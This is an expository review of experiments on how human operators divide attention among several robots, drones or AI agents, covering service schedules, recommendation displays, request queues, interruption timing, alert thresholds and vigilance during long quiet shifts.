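Crandall and colleagues built a simulation from four things they had observed in the eight-robot games:

- how a robot's state changes while the operator works with it
- how its state changes while it is left alone
- how long the operator takes to choose the next robot
- which robot the operator chooses

To predict the effect of a new service order, they changed only the last of these and ran the simulation again.

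The researchers sorted the robots into five states, such as waiting for a destination or making good progress. Robots making good progress always came last, which left 24 ways to rank the other four states. A schedule had one ranking for each of the eight minutes, so there were 24⁸, or about 110 billion, possible schedules. They searched these with a genetic algorithm. In each round, it scored 35 schedules in the simulation, kept the best two, and filled the rest of the next round by altering and recombining schedules from the current round. Schedules with better scores were more likely to be used.

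The resulting schedule gave low priority to sending robots into the building during the last three minutes. In minutes two to five, the robots were mostly left to find their own routes so the operator could set destinations and help with pickups. From the sixth minute, rerouting became a high priority so every robot inside could collect a token and get out. Rerouting was also the top priority in the first minute, but the researchers couldn't see why that would help.

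For teams of eight, the simulation predicted more than one extra token per game and less than half as many lost robots, which together would add nearly three points to the score. In further simulations, the schedule remained the best the researchers could find when they halved or doubled the switching time, or changed the value of a robot relative to a token. But it was no longer best for operators who were much faster or slower than average at finding cities, so a schedule computed for the average operator may be wrong for many individuals.

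### Free choice, recommendation and assignment

Twelve people who had never played before each supervised eight robots in three modes. With free choice, they clicked on whichever robot they wanted. With recommendations, they could still click on any robot, but the software highlighted in orange the ones that came first in the schedule. With assignment, they clicked a button labelled "Next" and the software picked the robot.

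| Mode | Choices that matched the schedule | Time per interaction, compared with free choice |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | About 50% | – |
| Recommendation | About 60% | About 0.6 seconds longer |
| Assignment | Over 95% | About 1.6 seconds longer |

Random choices would have matched the schedule about 30% of the time. The recommendations therefore changed behaviour only a little, so the assignment mode is the better test of the schedule. The average score in that mode was slightly lower than in the other two, but the differences among the three modes were not significant (p = 0.609).

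The original prediction failed partly because participants searched cities faster than in the first experiment. A computer upgrade had made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive, and the average search took 15 seconds instead of 20. Scores therefore rose for reasons unrelated to the schedule. When Crandall and colleagues put the new search times into the simulation, it still predicted too many tokens and less than half the number of lost robots they observed.

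They attribute much of the remaining error to the extra 1.6 seconds. An operator who chooses a robot has usually just looked at where it is and what it needs, while one who clicks "Next" may have to work out both on arrival. Assignment saves the operator the effort of choosing but can make them slower to understand the robot's situation again. The delay adds up when visits are short and frequent. An operator who made 60 visits in a 480-second game would lose 96 seconds.

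When the researchers added the longer interactions to the simulation, its predictions fell within the margins of error. This supports their explanation, but they made the adjustment after seeing the results, and they didn't measure what operators knew about each robot at the start of each visit. The original simulation also kept the length of each visit the same when the service order changed, whereas the real visits changed in length. This limits its practical use, because a designer would have to test a new order on people to find out how much it slows them down, and that test would make the prediction unnecessary.

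Operators rated their workload significantly lower with assignment than in either of the other modes, but many were frustrated that they couldn't choose. Eight of the 12 liked assignment least. Eight liked recommendations most, although nine said that the recommendations weren't ideal or important, and one ignored them because they were confusing. Several others said that a highlight had sometimes drawn their attention to a robot they would have missed, so a highlight can evidently be a useful reminder even to someone who disagrees with the ranking behind it.

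The lack of a significant difference in scores doesn't show that the three modes are equally good. If the difference between a person's scores in two modes had a standard deviation of three points across people, an experiment with 12 people would have an 80% chance of detecting a true average difference of about 2.7 points, which is nearly the whole predicted gain. Its chance of detecting a smaller difference would be lower. The published test also appears to treat the 36 scores as coming from 36 different people. A test that compared each person's scores with each other would usually be more sensitive.

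Crandall and colleagues conclude that software should guide operators' attention without dictating it. Their evidence is mainly that operators preferred this approach, since recommendations didn't produce significantly better scores than assignment or free choice.

### Timelines for several drones

Schedule aids show operators more of the upcoming work than a highlight on the next robot does. In Cummings and Mitchell's bombing-mission experiment, the four drones had to reach targets within set time windows. Three of the four groups of operators had a timeline of each drone's tasks for the next 15 minutes, and one of these groups also received recommendations for avoiding busy periods.

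All four groups did about equally well in the session with 7 unexpected events. In the session with 13, the group that received recommendations scored significantly worse than the others, including the group with only a text table.

The trouble came from a button that let operators request a later deadline for a target. In the busier session, operators with recommendations averaged 27 requests, compared with 16 for those with the plain timeline and 5 for those with the text table.

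Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee, in *The Impact of Intelligent Aiding for Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Schedule Management* (2007), trace this to the design of the display. The software muted the colours of the whole timeline except the predicted busy periods. A busy period 15 minutes away looked as definite as one five minutes away, though it was much less certain. A drone that was going to arrive late showed up only as a small misalignment on the timeline. Operators kept asking for delays to clear the highlighted conflicts, which gave them more work. This made them rely more on whatever stood out, so they asked for still more delays while drones ran late.

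This explanation is plausible, but it is based on the same 12 people, so it isn't an independent test of the result. The direct comparison between the plain timeline and the one with recommendations (p = 0.027) used three people per group.

None of these aids advised operators on how many systems to attend to. One overloaded operator attended to only two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to keep up with all four, missed six targets, and left one drone circling for nearly five minutes before noticing. Like the three people who left surplus robots outside the building, the first operator did better by attending to fewer systems. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that advice on how many systems to run could help as much as advice on which one to serve next.

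### Showing what a change would do

Cummings and colleagues redesigned the display to show the consequences of a delay before the operator requested one. Beside each drone's timeline they put a small figure called StarVis. It is a plain grey rectangle if the software predicts no problems in the next 15 minutes. Triangles appear on its left side for late arrivals and on its right for deadline conflicts. Their position shows the priority of the targets, and their height shows how many targets are affected. If the operator ticks a box beside a target, yellow triangles show which problems there would be if its deadline moved.

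*Global vs. local decision support for multiple independent UAV schedule management* (Cummings and Brezezinski, 2010) compared two versions of decision support for managing several drones' schedules. The local version let operators weigh options for one drone at a time, while the global version showed the combined effects of several changes across the drones. The global version was closer to the best overall schedule, but people performed better and had higher situation awareness with the local one, with no significant increase in workload. Cummings and Brezezinski suggest that a display summarising everything can give an operator too much to take in. A better schedule may therefore be less useful as guidance if the operator has to understand it before acting.

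Knowing which problems the automation can't handle also helps an operator decide when to intervene. Cook, Smallman and colleagues (2012), in *Guided Attention For Autonomous System Supervision*, had people monitor several simulated drone missions and sort events by how serious they were and whether the automation could deal with them. They compared four displays:

- events in a box separate from the map
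- events marked on the map
- events marked on the map and categorised by priority
- the same, with highlighting that people could tailor to their task

People were fastest and most accurate with the last two. They were significantly faster with tailored highlighting than with fixed categories, but setting it up correctly took so long that much of the advantage disappeared. Tailoring is therefore more likely to save time overall on a long shift with a stable task than on a short mission or one that keeps changing.

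### Putting robots' requests in order

A robot that can detect its own faults can ask for help, which spares the operator from checking every robot in turn. The designer must then decide how to present these requests. In *Attention allocation for human multi-robot control*, Chien, Lin and colleagues (2018) compared two kinds of queue for the requests with 48 students, who each supervised six simulated robots for 15 minutes. The students' main task was to spot victims in the robots' camera images and mark them on a map, and their secondary task was to rescue failed robots by steering them to the next point on their route.

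The open queue showed the state of all six robots in colour, and the student chose which to help. The forced queue showed one request at a time, starting with the quickest repair, and showed the next only after the student had dealt with it or given up on the robot. Repair times from a trial with 10 other people put a frozen camera first, delayed steering second and a lost map position last. Smith's rule gives the same order when delaying any robot does equal harm, so the order does not depend on which robot is most useful.

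Chien and colleagues also varied how reliably the robots' failures reached the queue. The queue reported 90% of failures for half of the students and 50% for the other half. The two queues and two levels of reliability made four groups of 12 students.

Robots came across significantly more victims when students had the open queue than when they had the forced queue (p = 0.024), although the researchers had expected the forced queue to do better throughout. When reports were 90% reliable, students with the forced queue rated their workload significantly lower than students with the open queue did (p = 0.010). At 50% reliability, the ratings were similar.

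When reports were 90% reliable, students repaired more robots, which kept exploring and passed more victims. But the students marked a smaller share of the victims that appeared on camera (p = 0.019), mainly in the open-queue group. Chien and colleagues think that a steady stream of repair requests took attention away from the cameras. They analysed the share of victims marked, not the number, so the students may still have found more people. Even so, a queue that covers only the secondary task can evidently distract an operator from the main one.

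The students' clicks support this account. The researchers fitted a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that infers unobserved states of mind from a sequence of actions. With the open queue at 90% reliability, students tended to pick a robot from the queue, steer it, switch it back to automatic and return to the queue. At 50%, they went to the cameras about 30% of the time after switching a robot back to automatic, which was rare at 90%. Students with the forced queue mostly selected robots through the cameras at both levels. However, the clicks don't show whether a student read a request in the queue before clicking on that robot's camera picture.

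Chien and colleagues conclude that the forced queue gives stable performance whether or not reports are reliable. That conclusion rests on finding no significant differences between groups of 12, so it has the same weakness as the null result with assigned robots. The two queues also differed in the order of requests and the amount of information on screen. A third group with an open list sorted by repair time would have shown whether the order or the missing information mattered.

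### Remembering where the operator has looked

Some guidance doesn't require estimating what each system is worth. *EyeFrame* (Taylor, Bilgrien and colleagues, 2015) used an eye tracker to record which parts of a screen a person had looked at. The software drew a dark red frame around the part the person had neglected longest and a paler one around the part neglected second longest. A frame disappeared once the person had looked inside it for about a third of a second.

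They tested it with a game in which each robot searched its own floor of a burning building for children and puppies to rescue. The robots moved semi-randomly and would eventually reach some of them, but a player could speed up a rescue by sending a robot straight to one. Players started with four robots and worked up to ten, with two and a half minutes at each number. The analysis covered 42 people in three groups: one saw the helpful frames, one saw frames that moved at random, and one saw none.

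People with the helpful frames scored higher than both other groups, and Taylor and colleagues describe the improvement as drastic. The people with these frames also had smaller pupils, which usually indicates less mental effort. The researchers think the frames spared people from having to remember where they had looked and decide where to look next.

*Human strategies for multitasking, search, and control improved via real-time memory aid* (Taylor, He and colleagues, 2015) analysed the same people's behaviour. Those with the helpful frames moved their eyes between floors more often but moved the mouse between floors less often. They also micromanaged less, more often sending robots straight to a target instead of steering them there in stages. The guidance seems to have improved both where people looked and how they used the robots' automation.

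The random frames may have done some harm. The researchers had told that group to ignore them, but it sent the fewest robots directly to children and micromanaged the most. Highlighting the wrong place can apparently be worse than highlighting nothing, even when people know the highlighting is meaningless. The group without frames is therefore the fairer comparison for judging the benefit of the helpful frames.

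Taylor and colleagues use too lenient a test of significance. They treat two groups as significantly different if their error bars, which extend one standard error in each direction, don't overlap. With about 14 people per group, bars that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.17. They also made many comparisons without correcting for how many they made. The main improvement in scores is probably real, because the researchers report very large effects and the aid beat both control groups, but the smaller behavioural differences need another test.

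The game also suited the aid unusually well. After a rescue, a new target could appear on the same floor, so the longer a player had ignored a floor, the more likely it was to need attention. This rule would fail for systems with very different neglect times. If one AI agent can safely run for an hour and another needs checking every five minutes, the agent ignored longest may be the one that least needs attention. Dividing the time since the last look by each system's neglect time would probably work better, if the designer knew the neglect times. A glance of a third of a second may also be long enough to see a puppy on a map but too short to notice an error in a page of code.

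### Why operators look from one robot to another

*Attune* describes a tool for learning why operators shift their attention, which eye tracking alone doesn't show. The tool records where operators look, replays some of the moments when their gaze moved from one camera view to another, and asks why they left the first view and why they went to the second. An AI model groups the explanations into patterns, which the operator can correct. The researchers hope designers will use the resulting profiles to adapt robots' behaviour, for example by making a robot on a low-risk job less distracting while another does something dangerous.

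The researchers tried the tool with 12 people who had no experience with gaze-based annotation. Each watched eight minutes of prerecorded video of two household robots, with three camera views per robot, and talked aloud to the robots to stay engaged. The researchers then calculated an attraction score for each kind of robot behaviour by dividing its share of the gaze shifts from the other robot by its share of the time. If a robot spent 10% of the time opening things and this drew 20% of the shifts, opening would score 2.

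Viewers looked at fine hand movements and purposeful actions more often than the time these took up would predict, and at driving around and standing idle less often. This is worrying for a supervisor, because a robot that stands still may be stuck. One participant reported being bored when a robot got stuck and paying attention again when it seemed to have found something. The viewers couldn't help a stuck robot, though, so they had less reason to watch it than a real operator would.

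People who watched the same setting, such as the kitchen, agreed fairly well about which actions drew their attention, scoring between 0.54 and 0.70 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Agreement across all 12 people was only 0.24, so guidance tuned in one setting may work poorly in another. But everyone saw a different combination of videos, and some talked constantly while others spoke only when something seemed wrong, so these differences may not be lasting traits of the people or the settings.

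The explanations are also less reliable than the gaze records. One participant couldn't tell whether the replay had restored a real memory or created a false one. Participants rated their final summaries 5.9 out of 7 for being reflective and helpful, so they found them convincing, but the rating doesn't show that the explanations were correct. *Attune* also does not test whether changing a display or a robot's behaviour to fit someone's profile improves supervision.

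### When guidance helps and when it harms

Guidance seems most useful when it gives operators a fact that they lack and that the software can determine reliably. For example, an eye tracker can record which robot the operator has gone longest without looking at, which people are bad at remembering while doing something else. The software that predicted busy periods for the drones was often uncertain, and its display hid the uncertainty. Designers could help by making distant or doubtful predictions less conspicuous, and never more conspicuous than existing problems.

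How tightly the software should control the operator's choice probably depends on what the operator has to understand before acting. Steering a robot with a frozen camera to its next waypoint takes little background, so a forced queue may save effort and do little harm. Judging whether an AI agent has chosen the right design can require knowing a long history of instructions and decisions. The 1.6 seconds lost in the robot game would be trivial when judging a design, but the time needed to recover that history might not be. None of these experiments measured the effect of assignment on tasks that take more than a few minutes. A system that assigns longer tasks would probably need to include a short summary of the situation with each request.

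Being free to ignore guidance protects operators only if they can recognise bad advice. Chien and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people with poor control of their attention relied more on automated aids, regardless of how reliable the aids were. The operators who most need help choosing may therefore be the least likely to notice when the software is wrong. Average scores can hide this, so a trial of a new aid should include some deliberately bad recommendations and check who follows them.

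## Experiments on alerts and the timing of interruptions

How much an alert harms the operator's other work depends on when it arrives and how often such alerts are worth reading. Most of the experiments below date from 1999 to 2016, and they mainly used games, office tasks or simple simulators. They are evidence about human memory and attention rather than about how people work with today's AI agents.

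### What an interruption costs

Suppose a developer is halfway through reading one agent's bug fix when a second agent asks which database to use. The developer has to notice the question, leave the bug fix, perhaps after finishing a line, and answer. They then have to go back to the bug fix and work out where they were.

People who are interrupted sometimes never return to what they were doing. In *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, McFarlane (2002) recounts how an air traffic controller interrupted a Northwest Airlines crew's pre-flight checklist in Detroit with new taxiing instructions. The crew didn't return to the checklist, took off with the flaps in the wrong position and crashed.

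People usually return to an interrupted task, but slowly. Resumption lag is the time from the end of the interrupting task to the person's first action in the original task. Altmann and Trafton (2004), in *Task Interruption*, measured it in 96 students who planned missions for simulated tanks. The computer interrupted them ten times in each 20-minute block by replacing the planning screen with a radar task lasting 30 to 45 seconds. Students took 3.8 seconds on average to make their first move after an interruption, twice the usual 1.9 seconds between moves. Resumption lag doesn't include any further time the person needs after that first move to understand the situation fully.

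Altmann and Trafton explain the delay through memory. While someone handles an interruption, their memory of what they meant to do next in the original task fades. To resume it, they need a cue that brings the intention back, such as a half-completed form. A warning before the interruption gives them time to link the intention to something they will see when they return.

They tested this with warnings of 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds. The planning screen stayed visible during the warning for half of the students and went blank for the other half. Seeing the screen made no difference with the two shorter warnings, but with the 8-second warning, students who could see it resumed significantly faster. With 6 seconds, the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

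These results only partly fit the memory account. If longer warnings gave people time to store cues, the students who could see the screen should have resumed faster as the warnings got longer. Instead, the difference between the two groups seems to have arisen because the students with a blank screen got slower. Altmann and Trafton acknowledge that part of the lag may be the time it takes to read the display again.

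Other experiments give the account more support. Trafton and colleagues (2003) found that people who had an eight-second warning resumed faster than people who had none, although the second group improved with practice. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) interrupted people solving simple puzzles. A chance to prepare helped them resume sooner, but changing the visual cues during the interruption made it harder for them to recall what they had been doing. In *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008) found that people took longer to resume after longer and more demanding interruptions, as one would expect if intentions fade and people have less chance to rehearse them.

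This suggests that a system's display should look the same when the operator returns as when they left. If an agent's window has scrolled several pages in the meantime, the cue is gone, but a marker at the last line the operator read might restore it.

The case for warning people before an interruption is weaker. Altmann and Trafton's software disabled the mouse during the warning, so students could not work for up to 8 seconds, while the extra delay after an interruption was only about 1.9 seconds. A warning makes sense only if the operator can keep working during it, or if the task takes much longer to resume than this one did.

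Some tasks probably take minutes to resume after an interruption. *Oasis* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2010) cites several studies in which people needed between 10 and 25 minutes to recover and resume an interrupted activity. These figures aren't directly comparable with laboratory results, because they measure the time to get fully back into an activity and not the time to a first click. But they suggest that the seconds measured in laboratories greatly understate the harm to someone reviewing a complicated piece of work.

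### Four ways to interrupt

McFarlane compared four methods of deciding when an interruption reaches a person:

- Immediate: the request takes over the screen as soon as it arrives.
- Negotiated: the computer announces the request, and the person decides when to deal with it.
- Mediated: software holds the request until it judges that the moment is good.
- Scheduled: requests come through only at fixed times.

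McFarlane had 36 people, most of them students, play a game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch diplomats jumping from an embassy. Each diplomat had to bounce three times in different places to reach safety, and 59 jumped in each trial of four and a half minutes. During each trial, players also received 80 matching tasks, in which they had to match a shape by form or colour. The matching task covered the game, which continued while hidden. After about an hour of practice, everyone tried every interruption method. McFarlane asked them to treat the game and the matching task as equally important.

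In the negotiated version, a 150-millisecond flash announced each request, and the player could switch between the tasks at any time. The mediating software counted the diplomats in the air. If no more than one was in the air, it interrupted at once. Otherwise, it let up to about six requests queue. The scheduled version switched to the matching task every 25 seconds. With every method except the negotiated one, players had to clear the whole queue before returning to the game.

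McFarlane's results, with methods grouped together where he found no clear difference between them, were as follows:

| What matters | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Saving diplomats | Negotiated | Scheduled |
| Handling requests promptly | Immediate | Negotiated, scheduled |
| Handling as many requests as possible | Immediate, mediated | Negotiated, scheduled |
| Working fast once a request is on screen | Negotiated, scheduled | Immediate |
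| Switching tasks rarely | Scheduled | Immediate |
| Players' preference | Negotiated, mediated | Immediate, scheduled |

McFarlane concludes that negotiation is the best method overall, except where small differences in promptness are critical, in which case immediate interruption is best.

*Coordinating the Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction* (McFarlane, 1999), an earlier account of the same experiment, reports that players sometimes put off requests for a long time when they could negotiate interruptions. They didn't use that time to match the shapes more carefully. Players made more wrong matches with immediate interruption than with negotiation, but they also attempted more matches, and the percentage they got wrong did not differ significantly. The evidence that immediate interruption makes people careless about the request itself is therefore weaker than the evidence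 that it harms their performance on the task it interrupts.

McFarlane noticed that players used the freedom to choose in two ways. Some seemed to keep track of the hidden game in their heads and did single matches during its gaps. Others concentrated on the game until it was quiet, then worked through every waiting request while new diplomats jumped unseen. He didn't test these observations, but the second habit would be risky for an operator, who might clear a long queue of questions while a vehicle drifts off course.

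Seventeen of the 36 players liked negotiation best, but five ranked it last. Players generally did best with the method they preferred, which is some reason to let operators choose. How players rated their own skills in a questionnaire beforehand didn't predict how well they did.

The comparison put schedules at a disadvantage because about seven requests piled up every 25 seconds, and the player had to clear them all while the game continued out of sight. A developer who answers agents' questions every half hour can usually stop reading code without it changing in the meantime. A schedule may therefore work much better for the developer than it did in the game, provided the agents have something else to do while they wait.

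The mediator was also very simple. It used the number of diplomats in the air, but not where they were or what the player was about to do, and its results were mostly middling. A mediator that timed interruptions better might have produced better results, and researchers tried to build one in later experiments.

### Waiting for a natural break

Iqbal and Bailey (2005), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments*, used the structure of a task to look for good moments to interrupt. In earlier work, they had used pupil size to track people's mental effort through each step of several office tasks. In this study, they took the boundary between steps where effort was lowest as the best moment to interrupt, and the boundary where it was highest as the worst. In document editing, for example, the best moment was between making the last edit and saving,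 and the worst was between placing the cursor and typing the change.

Twelve people planned routes, edited documents and sorted emails. In most trials, a news article appeared partway through, and they had to choose a headline for it before going on.

| When the article appeared | Average resumption lag |
|---|---|
| Best moment | 2.06 seconds |
| Random moment | 5.66 seconds |
| Worst moment | 6.69 seconds |

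The best moments were typically only a few seconds from the others, so a short delay cut the lag by more than half. Participants also rated interruptions at the best moments as less annoying, but the differences were not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.079 against the worst moments and 0.052 against random ones). People were more annoyed when they were interrupted, whatever the moment, than when they were not interrupted.

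Few designers can measure people's pupils during every task their software might interrupt, so Iqbal and Bailey (2006), in *Leveraging Characteristics of Task Structure to Predict the Cost of Interruption*, tried to predict resumption lag from a description of the task. They interrupted another 12 people at a range of boundaries and used the results to train a small neural network. Its inputs were how major the boundary was, how much the person had to keep in mind across it, and how difficult the next step was. The model then predicted with reasonably high accuracy whether interruptions at boundaries in different tasks would cause a short, medium or long lag. But someone still had to write out the steps of each task in advance, and people had to follow them.

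*Oasis* presents software that does not need such a description. It monitors a person's computer activity and uses statistical models to detect breakpoints, the moments when one meaningful unit of activity ends and the next begins. Iqbal and Bailey distinguish three sizes of breakpoint. For a programmer, a fine breakpoint might be switching from editing code to compiling it, a medium one switching to another source file, and a coarse one switching from programming to a media player. In earlier experiments, they found that interruptions at coarser breakpoints did less harm, but coarse breakpoints are also less frequent, so waiting for one delays the message.

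Iqbal and Bailey (2007), in *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling*, used models to detect breakpoints in people's own tasks and deliver notices at those points. The models detected breakpoints reasonably well but weren't good at telling the three sizes of breakpoint apart. Even so, people felt less frustrated and reacted faster when notices arrived at breakpoints than when they arrived immediately. The right size of breakpoint depended on what the notice was about, so the software needs information about the message as well as the person. A notice relevant to the current work may not need to wait for a major break.

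A field study also supports the idea. Attelia, a system that Ramos and Dey developed with colleagues, detects breakpoints in people's phone use and delivers notifications at those moments. Thirty people used it on their own phones for 16 days, and the researchers report that it reduced cognitive load by 33%. Most phone notifications can wait, though, so the result is weak evidence about how to time a request from a vehicle that has stopped in traffic.

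A person supervising several AI agents reaches an obvious coarse breakpoint after replying to one agent and before opening the next agent's window. Software could detect this without a statistical model. If the supervisor spends only a minute or two in each window, holding ordinary questions until the next breakpoint would delay them only slightly. During a 40-minute review, the software would have to look for smaller breaks.

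### Why a sensitive alert is mostly false

Good timing doesn't help much if the message wasn't worth sending. An alert system has to separate real problems from normal variation, and the signs of the two usually overlap. For example, an agent that has produced no output for three minutes may be stuck or may be running a long test. The designer has to choose a threshold, such as how many minutes of silence trigger an alert. Lowering the threshold catches more real problems but also produces more false alarms.

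How many alerts are true also depends on how common real problems are. Let b be the share of checks in which there is a real problem, s the share of real problems that trigger an alert, and f the share of normal cases that trigger one by mistake. The share of alerts that are true is then:

sb / [sb + f(1 − b)]

Suppose software checks a group of agents 1,000 times a day and 10 of those checks coincide with a real problem. An alert that catches 90% of problems and wrongly flags 5% of normal cases would catch 9 of the 10 problems but also flag about 50 of the 990 normal cases. Only 9 of 59 alerts, or about 15%, would be true. For more than half of them to be true, the alert would have to flag fewer than about 0.9% of normal cases.

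Suppose a higher threshold cuts false alarms to 1% of normal cases but catches only 70% of problems. The operator gets about 17 alerts a day, of which 7 are true. That is about 40 fewer false alarms than with the sensitive setting, but two more missed problems. If checking a false alarm takes 30 seconds, including the time to get back to work, the higher threshold saves 20 minutes a day. It is the better choice if missing a problem does less harm than losing 10 minutes of the operator's time. That may be true when an agent is stuck on a minor job, but not when one is about to delete customer records, so a single threshold for all kinds of problem is unlikely to be best.

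This calculation does not account for the effect of past false alerts on how operators respond. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* (Hinss, Brock and Roy, 2022) reviews evidence of alert fatigue, in which people become desensitised to warnings after repeated exposure. Researchers have found it in health care, mining and construction.

### What false alarms and misses do to attention

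Operators comply with an alert when they act on it, and rely on it when they leave a system alone because the alert is silent. False alarms should mainly weaken compliance, because operators learn that an alert often means nothing. Misses should mainly weaken reliance, because operators learn that a system may have a problem even when the alert is silent.

*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* describes a 2005 experiment in which Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked where people looked as they flew a simulated drone. Participants had to complete a demanding mission, watch the ground for targets and monitor gauges showing the drone's condition. One group had no alert for the gauges and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had alerts that were 60% reliable. One group's alert had a low threshold and produced false alarms, while the other's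 had a high threshold and produced misses.

Both kinds of error harmed attention. People whose alert missed problems looked at the ground less, apparently because they were checking the gauges themselves, while people whose alert gave false alarms were slower to look at the gauges when it went off.

Dixon and Wickens found a similar split in performance in two further simulated-drone experiments, published in 2006. When alerts were unreliable, false alarms were associated with worse handling of system failures, and misses were associated with worse performance on the other tasks. The two effects were largely independent.

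These experiments used one drone and automation much simpler than today's, but the difference between misses and false alarms matters for anyone supervising several systems. An alert that misses problems makes the operator check each system more often, which leaves less time for the others and so lowers the fan-out. False alarms also take up time, and they slow the response to a real emergency. The alert threshold therefore affects where attention suffers as well as how many errors occur. Reliability of 60% is very poor, and a better alert would presumably do less harm of both kinds.

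The form of an alert can matter too. McFarlane cites a 1992 study by Storch in which on-screen messages disrupted data entry more than phone calls or visitors did, possibly because people had to look at both the message and their work. Operators who already watch several displays might therefore do better with a sound for urgent problems. However, phone calls differ from on-screen messages in many other ways, and McFarlane's own experiment deliberately left sound out.

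### Choosing when to interrupt

Holding a request saves the operator time but makes a system wait. In Iqbal and Bailey's study of office tasks, moving an interruption from a random moment to the best one reduced resumption lag by 3.6 seconds. If a second of an agent's time were worth as much as a second of the operator's, holding a question would be worthwhile only if a good moment came within 3.6 seconds. If the operator's time were worth 20 times as much, the limit would be 72 seconds. For deep work that takes minutes to resume, the software could reasonably hold a question much longer. The calculation should also include other agents left idle. If three of them need the stopped agent's result, waiting does about four times as much harm.

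A delay of a few seconds can be far too long for a moving vehicle. A driverless car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 50 metres in 3.6 seconds. When a delay can cause harm that quickly, the request for help should interrupt the supervisor at once, and the car needs a way to stop safely by itself in case nobody answers.

Negotiation suits requests that can wait while the operator does something that an interruption would spoil, but nothing limits how long the operator can put them off. Players in McFarlane's game delayed requests even though he had told them the requests mattered as much as the game. Developers with several coding agents already overlook some waiting questions and could easily miss a brief flash like the one in the game, so a waiting request should stay visible until someone deals with it.

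Delivering requests at natural breaks suits a steady flow of ordinary requests if the software can detect the breaks. The delay needs a limit, though, because a person absorbed in their work may not reach a break for a long time. Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani, in *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, study a method called bounded deferral, in which the software holds a message until a better moment or until a maximum delay has passed. For an operator, the limit should depend on how long the system that sent the request can wait. An agent with an hour of other work left can wait for a coarse breakpoint, but a robot that will block a corridor in two minutes can't.

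Fixed schedules are easiest to justify when requests are frequent, none is urgent and the operator's own work can pause. If requests arrive at random, they wait half the interval on average, so a check every 15 minutes delays them by seven and a half minutes and occasionally by the full 15. (Some employers also use timed alerts to keep people awake on quiet shifts, which is a different purpose.)

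Most operators will receive some requests that can wait and a few that can't, so combining these rules will probably work better than using any one alone. Urgent requests could interrupt at once, and the rest could wait for a break, with a visible count of those waiting and a maximum delay. Immediate alerts would need a stricter threshold against false alarms than queued ones. If most of them were false, operators would learn to respond to them slowly, even in a real emergency.

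## Experiments on long quiet shifts and on training operators to divide attention

An operator can also have too little to do. If four drones fly themselves for an hour without trouble, the operator may be thinking about something else when one of them needs help. People get worse at detecting rare events as a quiet watch goes on, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Sharpe and Tyndall (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, trace its discovery to Mackworth's studies of radar operators during the Second World War. They also cite recent research in which lifeguards became significantly less vigilant within 10 minutes, whatever their experience.

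Psychologists disagree about why attention declines during long, quiet shifts. One theory is that paying attention uses up a limited mental resource. Another is that monotony makes people respond automatically, so their minds wander. Sharpe and Tyndall point out that the first theory doesn't easily explain why people recover so quickly after a short break, and that the second doesn't easily explain why attention also declines in tasks too complex to do automatically. The cause matters in practice because a tired operator needs rest, while a bored one may only need a different task.

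### How quickly attention falls

Kelley, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations*, had 22 US soldiers watch a map in a drone simulator and press a key when a symbol changed or a threat appeared. These events came 4 times a minute for two hours and 19 times a minute for another two hours. At the slower rate, the soldiers responded correctly to about 92% of events in the first 15 minutes, 88% in the next 15 and roughly 80% after that. At the faster rate, they averaged about 91%.

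Staying alert therefore looks harder in the quiet condition, but the evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. An analysis that combined both conditions found no significant effect on accuracy, and on a second day the soldiers' accuracy fell in the busy condition too. Kelley and colleagues also write that soldiers responded more slowly in the quiet condition, but the averages they print show the opposite.

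The decline can take longer to appear when the work is more varied. In *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019), 131 students each supervised four simulated drones for two hours, with about two tasks a minute. In the hardest task, software marked enemy tanks in an image, and the student had to approve or reject a strike. The software was right 60% of the time for half the students and 87% for the others.

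With the less reliable software, accuracy on this task held up for about 45 minutes, fell over the next hour and recovered sharply in the last 15 minutes. With the more reliable software, the dip was smaller. The students could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes, so the recovery probably came from a final burst of effort. Each 15-minute block contained only seven to nine images, so differences in how hard they were may also explain some of the changes in accuracy.

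Tired students accepted the software's strike recommendations less and less often, even when it was right 87% of the time. Wohleber et al. had expected them to rely on it more. The researchers suggest that judging a recommendation is itself a task, and that tired people drop it to save effort. Fatigue can therefore make operators disregard good advice rather than become complacent.

### Four hours with almost nothing to do

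In *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, Hart (2010) studied a much quieter job. Each participant supervised four simulated vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed the hostile ones. The vehicles took almost an hour to cross the map. There were only four targets, and one became detectable each hour. The software prompted participants for a decision on a new plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes.

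Three people at a time worked in the same room on separate missions. They had snacks, a second screen with internet access, and any books and phones they had brought. The best performer would win a $250 gift card. Hart tested 39 people, but software failures spoiled the data from nine, which left 30.

The mission required only about 1.9% of the operators' time, or less than five minutes in four hours. On average, they spent 11.4%, or about 27 minutes, working with the software, not counting time when they only watched. They created the extra work themselves by ordering more searches and requesting more new plans. The total time they spent working with the software did not differ significantly with how often it prompted them for a decision.

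This extra work had mixed effects. People who interacted more with the software found targets and destroyed hostile ones sooner, but their vehicles tracked targets less well. The software did the tracking, and Hart thinks frequent changes interrupted it. Giving a bored operator more controls may therefore keep them alert but make the automation perform worse.

Hart used video recordings to classify each person's attention. On average, people concentrated on the mission for 34% of the time, watched it while doing something else for 22%, and ignored it for the remaining 44%. Concentration fell over the first three hours and then levelled off. Because only one new target appeared each hour, the experiment could show that people watched less but not that they missed more events.

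### What the best performers did

The winner concentrated for 75% of the session and was distracted for 12%. The runner-up scored almost as well, although Hart classed him as distracted for 37% of it. Later accounts put that figure from almost a third to 45%. He spent about two hours arguing about politics but turned back to his mission around 42 times an hour. When he looked away, the woman he was arguing with turned to a project on her laptop, and she was not among the top eight.

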